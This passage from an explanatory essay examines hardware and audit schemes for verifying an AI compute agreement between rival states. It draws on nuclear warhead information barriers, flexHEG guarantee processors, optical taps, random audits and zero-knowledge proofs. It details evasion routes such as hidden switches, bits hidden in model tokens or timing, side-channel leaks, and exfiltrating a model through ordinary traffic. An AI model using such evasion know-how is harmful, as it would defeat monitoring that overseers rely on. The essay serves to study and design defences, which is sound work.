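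Some protection can go into the chip package. *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a November 2026 company press release on TechPowerUp, announces programmable chips with a second piece of silicon, containing sensors, bonded over the back. The chip will not start if someone damages or removes this layer. AMD has also improved the circuits that detect voltage disturbances, including simultaneous ones on two supplies. The company expects to provide samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

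This product suits the idea of building a treaty chip from an FPGA, but it makes inspection harder. The protective layer would probably prevent the infrared photographs that Huang takes through the back of a chip, and it would break MacArthur and colleagues' rule against black boxes. The press release gives no results from independent attacks.

Physical guarding works well in ordinary cloud computing. *TEE Anchor* points out that interposers require direct access to the machine, so tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to them. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, some enclave users began checking that their machines were in such data centres. In a treaty, the guards work for the host, so knowing where the machine is doesn't help the inspector. The inspector needs its own seals and cameras around the chip, or a room that neither side can enter alone.

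Emission control mainly protects the host. A metal enclosure weakens radio signals, a filtered power supply hides changes in current, and a reporting cable that sends one short message at a fixed time can carry little other information. These measures also limit what a hidden transmitter could send to the inspector. But they don't stop a host that gets inside the enclosure, and they make it harder for the inspector to see what the chip is doing. Heat still has to escape, so the parties might add a heater that keeps the total power constant.

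There is little evidence yet of how well these measures would work against a state. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures, tamper-proofing on AI chips and small clusters that both sides can secure as unfinished research problems. They caution that many verification technologies have not been built or stress-tested, and that states could probably get around the hardware-based ones until research advances substantially. They recommend that companies and intelligence agencies attack the proposed designs before anyone depends on them. For a treaty chip, these testers should get what the host would have, including the full design, plenty of spare chips and several months in a private laboratory.

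## How nuclear arms control tried to build jointly trusted processors

Since the late 1980s, engineers have tried to build electronics that rival states could both trust for inspecting nuclear warheads. Treaties between the United States and Russia mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. The latest, New START, expired in February 2026. If a treaty limited the warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that a sealed container held one. They could measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals secrets of the weapon's design.

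### Information barriers

An information barrier takes the full measurement, analyses it without displaying it, and shows only a permitted result, such as a green or red light. Some barriers check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a minimum amount of plutonium. Others compare the measurement with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine because inspectors saw it chosen at random from a deployed missile. The template is also secret, so the parties have to store it safely.

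Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, review the main prototypes:

| System | Origin | Method | Processor | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Brookhaven National Laboratory, late 1980s | attributes | Intel 186 and an FPGA | custom |
| AMS/IB | US researchers, for talks with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency | attributes | Intel 386 and 486, in five computers | DOS and Windows |
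| TRIS | Sandia | template | 586, in two computers | DOS |
| NG-AMS | successor to AMS/IB | attributes | x86 for measurement, 8-bit 8051 for the barrier | Windows XP and custom |
| UK–Norway | joint project begun in 2007 | attributes | 8-bit microcontroller | custom, open source |

Most of these teams said that simplicity would build confidence, but few achieved it. Kütt and Glaser say success requires that the host allow measurements on classified objects and that the inspector have high confidence in the results. No system has met both conditions at once.

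One difficulty is who supplies the equipment. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, reports that project participants usually conclude that the host will, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely hard. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written from the viewpoint of security testers, warns that information barriers and tamper-indicating seals could provide only a feeling of security.

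### The Sandia and VNIITF processors

Sandia developed a "trusted processor" for information barriers. VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, evaluated it and began designing its own. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007), which has a co-author from Sandia, describes the Russian design.

The designers worried most about a "hidden switch", which lets a device work correctly in tests and give false results in real inspections. The switch needs both something that changes the result and a channel through which someone can activate it.

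The VNIITF team thought the software could be fully inspected. They ruled out operating systems and planned to write a minimal program in assembly language, where each line corresponds to one processor instruction. An inspector could then compare the source code directly with the contents of memory. Geelhood (2001) had recommended similar rules for American equipment, including keeping the hardware simple, disabling unused parts, and using little or no operating system.

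For hardware, the team did not think inspection could ever be enough. Even with complete documentation, nobody could quickly confirm that the silicon matched it. They therefore assumed that any component might contain a "shadow processor" and tried to make it impossible to activate. Their rules included:

- buying ordinary components on the open market from different makers;
- using circuit boards with only two layers, so that inspectors can see every connection without X-rays;
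- shielding the housing against incoming and outgoing signals, without noise generators, because an extra transmitter would itself arouse suspicion;
- erasing all sensitive data if someone opens the housing or a detector inside it picks up a suspicious signal;
- displaying the result after a fixed time, because the length of the calculation could reveal something about the warhead's material.

The last rule addresses the same timing leak as the phrase "in every cycle" in the treaty chip's requirement. But the shielding cannot block the measurement itself, so a host could activate a hidden switch by placing a small radioactive source beside the warhead to create a recognisable pattern.

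Kryukov and colleagues thought programmable logic met their requirements best but would take a long time to develop. They preferred a signal-processing chip to a general-purpose microprocessor, which needs more supporting chips and is harder to understand.

Little is public about what the laboratories learned from each other. The 2007 paper says that evaluating Sandia's processor informed the Russian design, but it does not report what the evaluation found or describe an American evaluation of the Russian processor. VNIITF was still developing its processor then, and Kütt and Glaser's review twelve years later does not mention it.

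### Separating secret from public

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) uses two computers in one tamper-proof enclosure. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement and passes a non-sensitive result to the "black" computer, which communicates with the user. To protect its secrets, the host can therefore focus on the link between them. If that link can carry only one yes-or-no answer per inspection, a compromised black computer can receive nothing more. The separation protects the inspector less, because the red computer could still send a false answer.

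Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) extend the idea in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The host supplies the red hardware, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each party has its own black side. The host then knows that the inspector has not hidden a transmitter in the hardware, and the inspector knows what calculation the firmware is meant to perform.

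*Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* uses an FPGA because it has less unneeded functionality than a microprocessor. The parties could also use the same hardware with different sensors, so they would not have to work out new certification and authentication procedures for every instrument.

Under this arrangement, the inspector still has the harder job of detecting cheating. The host's engineers can read the inspector's firmware and could analyse it with formal tools, while the inspector has to look for tampering in the host's silicon. However, a host that built the hardware before seeing the firmware would find it harder to plan a precise change to the answer.

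### Making the electronics easy to inspect

*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) described two ways around the impasse: using very old electronics, or avoiding electronics in the critical parts of the measurement.

Kütt and Glaser built a detector around an Apple IIe computer, whose 6502 processor is a 1970s design with only 4,237 transistors. They argue that such a simple processor has little room for hidden functions, and that nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planned a back door for an inspection system that didn't exist yet.

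The detector counts gamma rays in twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with a template. If *M_i* is the measured count in range *i* and *T_i* is the template's count, the program computes

*χ²* = the sum over all twelve ranges of (*M_i* − *T_i*)² / *T_i*.

For example, if the template has 400 counts in one range and the object has 460, that range adds 60²/400, or 9, to the score. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed threshold. In tests with laboratory sources, the score clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, using 150 measurements of each. A measurement takes two to three minutes, and the program is about 4,000 bytes long.

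Hobbyists have reconstructed the 6502's whole circuit from photographs, so an inspector can compare a chip with their reconstruction. But manufacturers still make the 6502, so the parties would have to show that a particular chip was old or matched the original circuit. The detector's other parts include a chip that digitizes its signal and a sealed high-voltage module. Kütt and Glaser do not propose a formal proof, although the processor is much smaller than many that model checkers have verified.

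In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) go further and use no programmable parts. Their barrier has about 500 components, such as resistors, capacitors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test separately.

The instrument fires pulses of neutrons at an object. Slower neutrons arrive at the detector later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so a shortage of neutrons at certain arrival times identifies the isotope. After each pulse, a capacitor charges at a steady rate, so its voltage shows how much time has passed. The circuit counts neutrons only while the voltage is between two agreed levels. At other times, a transistor diverts the detector's signal to ground. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal.

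The barrier displays a count, which reveals more than a yes-or-no answer would, so the host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The inspector can then compare two objects without working out the properties of either. In tests, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium plates, standing in for a genuine warhead part, from depleted uranium plates, standing in for a fake.

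Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a malicious component, and they leave the detector, cables and power supply for later work. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) addresses the detector with a passive material designed to produce trustworthy data without trusted electronics.

### Never recording the secret

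Glaser's second approach avoids recording the secret at all. Suppose a host wants to prove that objects A and B are identical. Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe a procedure that works like this:

1. The host prepares two films, each already exposed with a negative image of A, and seals them in envelopes.
2. The inspector randomly chooses which envelope goes with which object.
3. The parties send radiation through each object onto its film, which adds a positive image to the negative.
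4. They open the envelopes. If an object matches its negative, the film is a uniform grey.

If B were fake, the host would have to prepare a different negative for it, and the inspector's random choice would expose the trick half the time. With 26 objects and one fake, the special negative would be paired with the fake only once in 26 tries, so the host would have a 96% chance of being caught. The mismatched films would then also reveal part of the design.

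The authors define security almost exactly as the two-run property does for the treaty chip. If two secrets *X* and *X′* both satisfy the claim being checked, the inspector's observation *Y* must have the same probabilities in both cases:

*Y | X = Y | X′*.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a version of this method with neutrons and non-electronic detectors. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed another that scrambles the measurement physically, without electronics or software. These methods require careful handling because a misaligned object could expose part of its image. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a system designed to protect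 most useful information, but not necessarily all of it. All of these methods need a physical object to compare, so they have no obvious counterpart for a chip that counts computing work.

Another protocol from Philippe, Barak and Glaser would suit such a chip better. The inspector supplies an information barrier that gives a one-bit answer, and the host uses it once, out of the inspector's reach. The host commits to the answer, so that the answer can't be changed later, and then takes the device apart. The host releases the answer only if it finds nothing suspicious in the device. This removes the conflict over who has the device last, but a host could avoid releasing a bad result by claiming to have found something suspicious.

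*A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple prototype from Sandia that records measurements only in encrypted form. Inspectors can take the encrypted data away and analyse it later without decrypting it. The cryptography is provably secure, but the parties still have to trust that the device encrypted a real measurement. The host must also accept that its secrets will be kept outside the building in encrypted form, perhaps for decades.

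### Comparing detectors

Inspectors could also look for tampering with differential fuzz testing, which involves giving the same varied and often strange inputs to systems that should behave alike and looking for differences. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists two recent papers on the technique. Vavrek and colleagues applied it to arms control sensors in December 2025, and in January 2026 Li, Vavrek and Peisert extended it to comparisons between separate gamma-ray detectors.

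This kind of test can examine a whole working instrument, including parts that a proof about RTL would leave out. But like other tests, it would probably miss a hidden switch that responds only to a rare signal. It would also miss tampering if the host had altered both detectors in the same way, because their results would still agree.

### The role of formal proof

None of these programmes appears to have produced a formally verified information barrier. Kütt and Glaser report no formal verification of any prototype they review, and VNIITF planned to rely on inspecting the code and shielding the hardware. Most proofs in this field concern cryptography. They show that a protocol or an encrypted calculation reveals no extra information if the equipment behaves as described, but they do not show that the equipment behaves that way.

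Sandia came closest to using formal proof for inspection equipment. Under Brotz's 2019 framework, the parties would compare the RTL with the agreed requirements, which is what a machine-checked proof does, and other Sandia researchers formally compared RTL with finished mask data. But there is no public record of one nuclear state giving another a machine-checked proof of its inspection equipment, so nuclear arms control has not tested whether a rival would accept one.

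### "No accepted method"

Some writers on AI agreements cite this history as a reason to give up on jointly trusted chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises researchers to put much less effort into general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. It quotes "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

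The paper's links suggest that the quotation comes from the 2016 article by Kemp and colleagues, which mainly proposes a new verification method. The statement is therefore probably ten years old. Cankaya uses the same quotation in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, after saying that nuclear researchers "failed" to build mutually trusted electronics. The working paper makes the narrower claim that they failed to build anything beyond extremely minimal chips.

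In 2016, seven years after seL4's first correctness proof, the statement was already too strong as a claim about designs. The proofs by Athalye and by Lau and colleagues have since weakened it further. They rule out every vulnerability of the kind their theorems describe, but not other kinds.

The statement still holds for manufactured systems. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during chip production. Kowitt and colleagues say that inspectors cannot currently confirm that a chip with millions of transistors at about 50 nanometres has no undeclared logic. That is somewhat too pessimistic, since Puschner and colleagues found every planted change in their older chips, but such a result does not prove that a chip has no other changes.

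A mathematically sound method is not "accepted" until two rival governments have agreed to rely on it, and later proofs have not changed that.

Cankaya's working paper treats foreign-made chips as untrusted even after inspection, but makes an exception for foreign software that can be formally verified. It calls formally verified logic the only way to process information securely against every kind of software attack, and recommends it for very small devices that each party builds for itself.

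## Where proved logic could fit in an AI agreement between rivals

Designers of AI agreements disagree about who would have to believe a proof. If one device serves both parties, the proof has to convince both of them, and both have to confirm that it applies to the same chip. If each party builds its own device and the two parties compare results, the proof for each device only has to convince its builder.

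### A guarantee processor that both sides trust

The most ambitious proposal for a joint device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves. The guarantee processor could sign statements, for instance that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations. If the parties want enforcement, it could also stop the AI chip from breaking a rule.

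Counting operations across many chips is harder than the treaty chip's simple addition. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back marked "3,000". If A adds that figure to its own count, it counts its 2,000 operations twice and reports 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. Engineers would have to prove that this rule works across a network of processors, including when some of them fail midway.

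The firmware would also keep changing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI chip might stop working unless its guarantee processor receives an update every three months, and each update might need signatures from several states. Athalye's method could recheck a changed program well within that time, but only for a short program on a very small processor. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor fast enough to recompute the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Engineers could make the proof easier by splitting the job between a small verified processor, which holds the keys and makes the decisions, and a fast unverified one that does the arithmetic.

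States would come to trust the device gradually. Petrie and colleagues imagine experts from each side questioning every design decision, taking sampled components apart and monitoring the factories. They accept that the first version would not be entirely trustworthy.

### Six layers and a shared data centre

Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, avoid relying on any single device. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

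- security features inside AI chips;
- network taps, which record data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

If two layers each miss 30% of violations and fail independently, only 9% of violations get past both. But the failures may not be independent, because a technician working for the host could tamper with the taps and the power sensors on the same day.

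The layer inside the AI chips has the most severe security problems. Baker and colleagues note that chip companies usually favour speed over security, that a rival may not trust the designer or the factory, and that nobody can repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They consider formal verification of a narrow design one of the more ambitious ways to secure the equipment. Their example is a lightweight operating system with a small hypervisor, which might have tens of thousands of lines of code instead of millions. That looks less ambitious now that Amazon has put a partly verified isolation component into production. The layers also mean that less depends on any one proof, because the sensors and the whistleblowers would still be in place if a verified tap had an error.

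*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, combines narrow-purpose devices with a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya and colleagues build on its idea of "digital perimeters", which commit the host to a record of the traffic crossing a cluster's boundary. The narrow devices could be small enough for proofs to cover completely, but the shared data centre would contain whole computers, so proofs could probably cover only selected parts of it.

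### Letting each side trust only its own chips

Cankaya advises against jointly trusted processors and instead proposes a design in which the two sides jointly inspect only simple optical and mechanical parts. The most important part is the splitter, made by fusing glass fibres so that light entering one leaves through two. A splitter contains no logic, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

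Each side then builds its own digital devices and uses formal verification to protect them from the other side. For example, the inspector's tap has to read data packets that the host has written. A malicious packet might be labeled as having 9,000 bytes to follow when only 60 do, and a badly designed circuit could jam or include leftover data in its calculation. The inspector's engineers could prove that the tap handles every possible packet correctly, and they would not have to show the host the proof or even the design.

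#### From the tap to the audit

The tap computes hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data, such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash. The host can therefore hand over a hash today and reveal the data later, without being able to change it in between. Suppose an AI model in the host's data centre answers a customer's question:

1. The answer leaves the servers through an optical fibre, and a splitter copies the light to the inspector's tap.
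2. The tap hashes a fixed group of packets. It does not know where the answer begins or ends.
3. A converter belonging to the host receives the hash as light, turns it into an electrical signal and sends it on as new light at a set time. This removes signals that the tap might have hidden in the timing or colour of its light. Another splitter lets the inspector's device check that the converter did not alter the hash.
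4. The host computes the same hash from its own copy of the packets, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. The host also keeps the packets and a list stating, for instance, that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 cover the answer to request 42.
6. Weeks later, the inspector picks hash 5,017 at random and sends its number over a one-way link to a sealed audit room inside the host's facility.
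7. The host supplies the packets, the AI model and the settings it used. Three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the host, the inspector and a third party, check the packets against the stored hash.
8. Each set reassembles the answer, runs the model again to see whether it gives the same result, and applies the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
9. If all three agree, a short verdict leaves the room and both sides receive it.

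If the packets are missing or have the wrong hash, the host has failed the audit. If the second run gives a different answer, the host may have lied about its settings, or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers disagree, no verdict is released. A dishonest computer could cause a disagreement on purpose to signal one bit, so the parties must also limit how many of these failures they accept.

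The second run needs a powerful AI chip, which nobody can verify completely. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted processor send the chip the inputs but not the claimed answer, then compare the results itself. A compromised chip would then have no answer to copy. However, the host supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in them, perhaps in an unused part of the model. Running the model on chips from different suppliers would make this trick harder.

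#### Specifying the tap

A proof that the tap outputs correct hashes would still leave two possible leaks. The first comes from predictable data. If a group of packets contained only "yes" or "no", the inspector could hash both words and see which one matched. The host could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each group before the tap hashes it.

The other leak is through the taps' signatures. Cankaya has the taps sign their hashes, but the host does not have a tap's private key and so cannot recompute its signatures. With ECDSA, a dishonest tap could hide data in the one-time number used for each signature, just as a dishonest treaty chip could. The parties should instead use a method that allows only one valid signature per message, and the host can check that signature with the tap's public key.

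### What random audits can rule out

The inspector cannot rerun everything, but a random sample can limit how much cheating goes unnoticed. If a share *p* of the records contains violations, the chance that *n* random audits find none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fraction *p* = 1% of the records contain violations, the chance that *n* = 300 audits all find nothing is (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So if 300 audits find nothing, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the records contain violations. In general the limit is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 5%.

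| Audits with no violation found | Violations are below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a data centre ten times as large needs no more audits to reach the same percentage limit. The limit also falls as more days of audits pass without a finding. If the inspector makes 300 audits a day for 90 days and finds nothing, the limit on the average share over the whole period is about 0.01%.

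The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses records at random after the host has committed to them, and that each audit detects any violation in the record it covers. If audits detect only half of those violations, 300 clean audits rule out only violation rates above 2%.

Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answering 17 billion requests a day. Even one per cent of that is 170 million requests, or roughly the work of 2,000 chips if all requests are the same size. But a host could put its forbidden work into a few very long jobs, so the inspector should select records in proportion to the computing work behind them. Sampling is also a poor way to enforce a rule against something that does harm even once, such as using an approved model to help design a biological weapon.

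#### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cankaya's backup plan replaces the audit room with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic certificates that show a computation gave a stated result but don't reveal its private inputs. Unlike a theorem about a processor, which covers every run, a zero-knowledge proof covers only one run of one program.

A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one AI chip to produce such a certificate for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 a day, enough to limit violations to about 0.03%. But leading models are much larger, and these systems work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounding of a real AI chip.

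### Cheaters who must stay hidden

Cankaya assumes that a state cheating on an agreement wants to avoid being caught, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. Such a state has no reason to cheat if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. The inspector can therefore accept imperfect devices. Even a check with a 1% chance of exposing the host each day has a 95% chance of exposing it within 300 days.

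That figure is right only if the chance of being caught each day is independent of the days before. But a host can rehearse on copies of the equipment, as Cankaya acknowledges, and it would use only methods that had worked every time. The argument also fails if the gain is big enough, because a state that expected to win a decisive lead in AI might not care about being caught near the end.

Accidental failures also weaken deterrence. If one audit in 10,000 fails because of a hardware fault, an inspector making 10,000 audits a day will see about one false alarm a day, and a cheating host could pass off a real violation as a hardware fault. If the inspector excuses one failure, the limit from 10,000 audits rises from 0.03% to about 0.05%. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that classifies each failure as an error or cheating, but leaves its design open.

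The argument applies less to the host. An inspector can tolerate a small amount of undetected cheating, but a host cannot undo a leak of its AI model. The audit room holds that model alongside computers the inspector controls, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits there could matter. Proofs of confidentiality would therefore be most useful in the devices that control what leaves the room.

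### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A host could also run forbidden work inside the monitored cluster and hide the results in ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues design a gateway to prevent this by overwriting the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, then releasing packets on a fixed schedule. Some replacement values have to be random. The two sides generate these jointly, because a side that chose them alone could hide a message in them.

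The gateway cannot rewrite the AI model's answers. Language models choose each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and reruns do not always match exactly because of rounding. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token for hidden data. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

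enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. By comparison, faking hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The remedy is to make reruns exact. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a small model, Qwen3 4B, by recording the settings that affect rounding and imitating the original chip in software.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead measures how much of the information in an answer a permitted computation cannot explain. If that computation gives the observed token a probability of 50%, the token could carry one hidden bit; at 99%, it could carry about 0.014 bits. This design also doesn't rely on the other side's hardware.

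Data could also leak out as radio waves or through the power cables. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, enclosures, sensors and jamming might hold such leaks to a few thousand bits per second for under 1% of the cluster's cost. At 5,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak, but a page of research findings would take only a few seconds. The cost estimate is very preliminary because it comes from a three-week study.

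### Three components compared

| Component | Size | What engineers have proved at a similar scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing tap | probably thousands of lines of RTL | Athalye's signer and password hasher, with circuits of 3,000 to 13,500 lines, including their software |
| Guarantee processor and firmware | a fast processor, encryption circuits and firmware that changes | timing properties of the MegaBOOM processor core, and separately the 8,700 lines of C in seL4 |
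| AI accelerator | 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip, with memory, network links and 10 to 40 small control processors | apparently some security logic on Nvidia's control processors |

The estimate for the tap is rough. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research project that produced a small device to check another processor's results before releasing them. The device has 3,543 lines of hardware code, which he considers suitable for formal verification. Athalye's password hasher shows that engineers can already prove a complete device of this size, down to its wires. The hasher would be far too slow for a tap, which may have to handle 100 billion bits per second. A tap that fast would need many copies of the hashing circuit working in parallel, but a proof about one copy could cover them all.

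Only separate, partial proofs exist at the scale of a guarantee processor, and nobody has combined them into one theorem about a processor and its firmware.

Even writing the specification for a whole AI accelerator would be a major project. Petrie and Aarne don't need that specification, and neither does Cankaya, because they all treat the accelerator as untrusted and check it from outside.

### Time, cost and what each side would answer

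Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and adapting existing tamper-evidence methods for the enclosure another 2 to 10. They estimate that the whole research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the devices are easy to add to existing equipment, deployment could follow in two to four years. If chip manufacturers have to build them in, devices with flexHEGs might take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in leading AI development. These figures date from April 2025, when the goal was deployment by 2027. A programme that started today would finish between late 2028 and late 2030 even on the faster schedule. AI systems that write RTL and proofs may shorten the design work, but they will do less to speed up manufacturing and installation.

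Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a software simulation that handles 39 million bits per second, about 2,500 times too slow for one typical data-centre link. They argue that other engineers have already built the main parts at full speed, though nobody has tested the whole device in hardware. Their targets for the complete system are a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%, and installation in weeks or months.

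Cankaya argues that an agreement may come before anyone can finish building a flexHEG, and that a rival could never rule out a Trojan in the device's silicon. Supporters of the flexHEG could answer that taps and guards work only at sites the inspector knows about. A guarantee processor stays with its chip, so it could stop the chip from running in a secret data centre.

A commenter raises the same objection in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online discussion of Cankaya's design, arguing that rivals would still need a trusted way to track chips because a government and its companies could secretly build a data centre together. The respondent agrees but treats this as a separate and mostly political problem. FlexHEGs would not remove the problem either, because a state could make chips without them. Petrie and colleagues therefore want inspectors to monitor chip factories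 and register every powerful AI chip.

Cankaya's system also requires both sides to trust more than its slogan suggests: the third party's computers, the installation of the cables and the security of the audit room. These are easier to inspect than a processor with millions of transistors, but a corrupt guard or a hidden cable could compromise them.

The two approaches could be combined. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting two out of three decide. If the host and the inspector each supplied one, neither would have to trust the other's processor, but the third supplier's would settle every dispute between them. Requiring all the processors to agree, as Cankaya does in the audit room, removes that power but lets either side block a result.

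Under either rule, honest devices built by rivals have to produce exactly the same output for the same input. So the parties would still have to write one formal specification together, even if each kept its own design and proof secret. If two devices gave different outputs, engineers could run the specification on the same input to see which device was wrong, but they could not tell from this whether the cause was a fault or sabotage.
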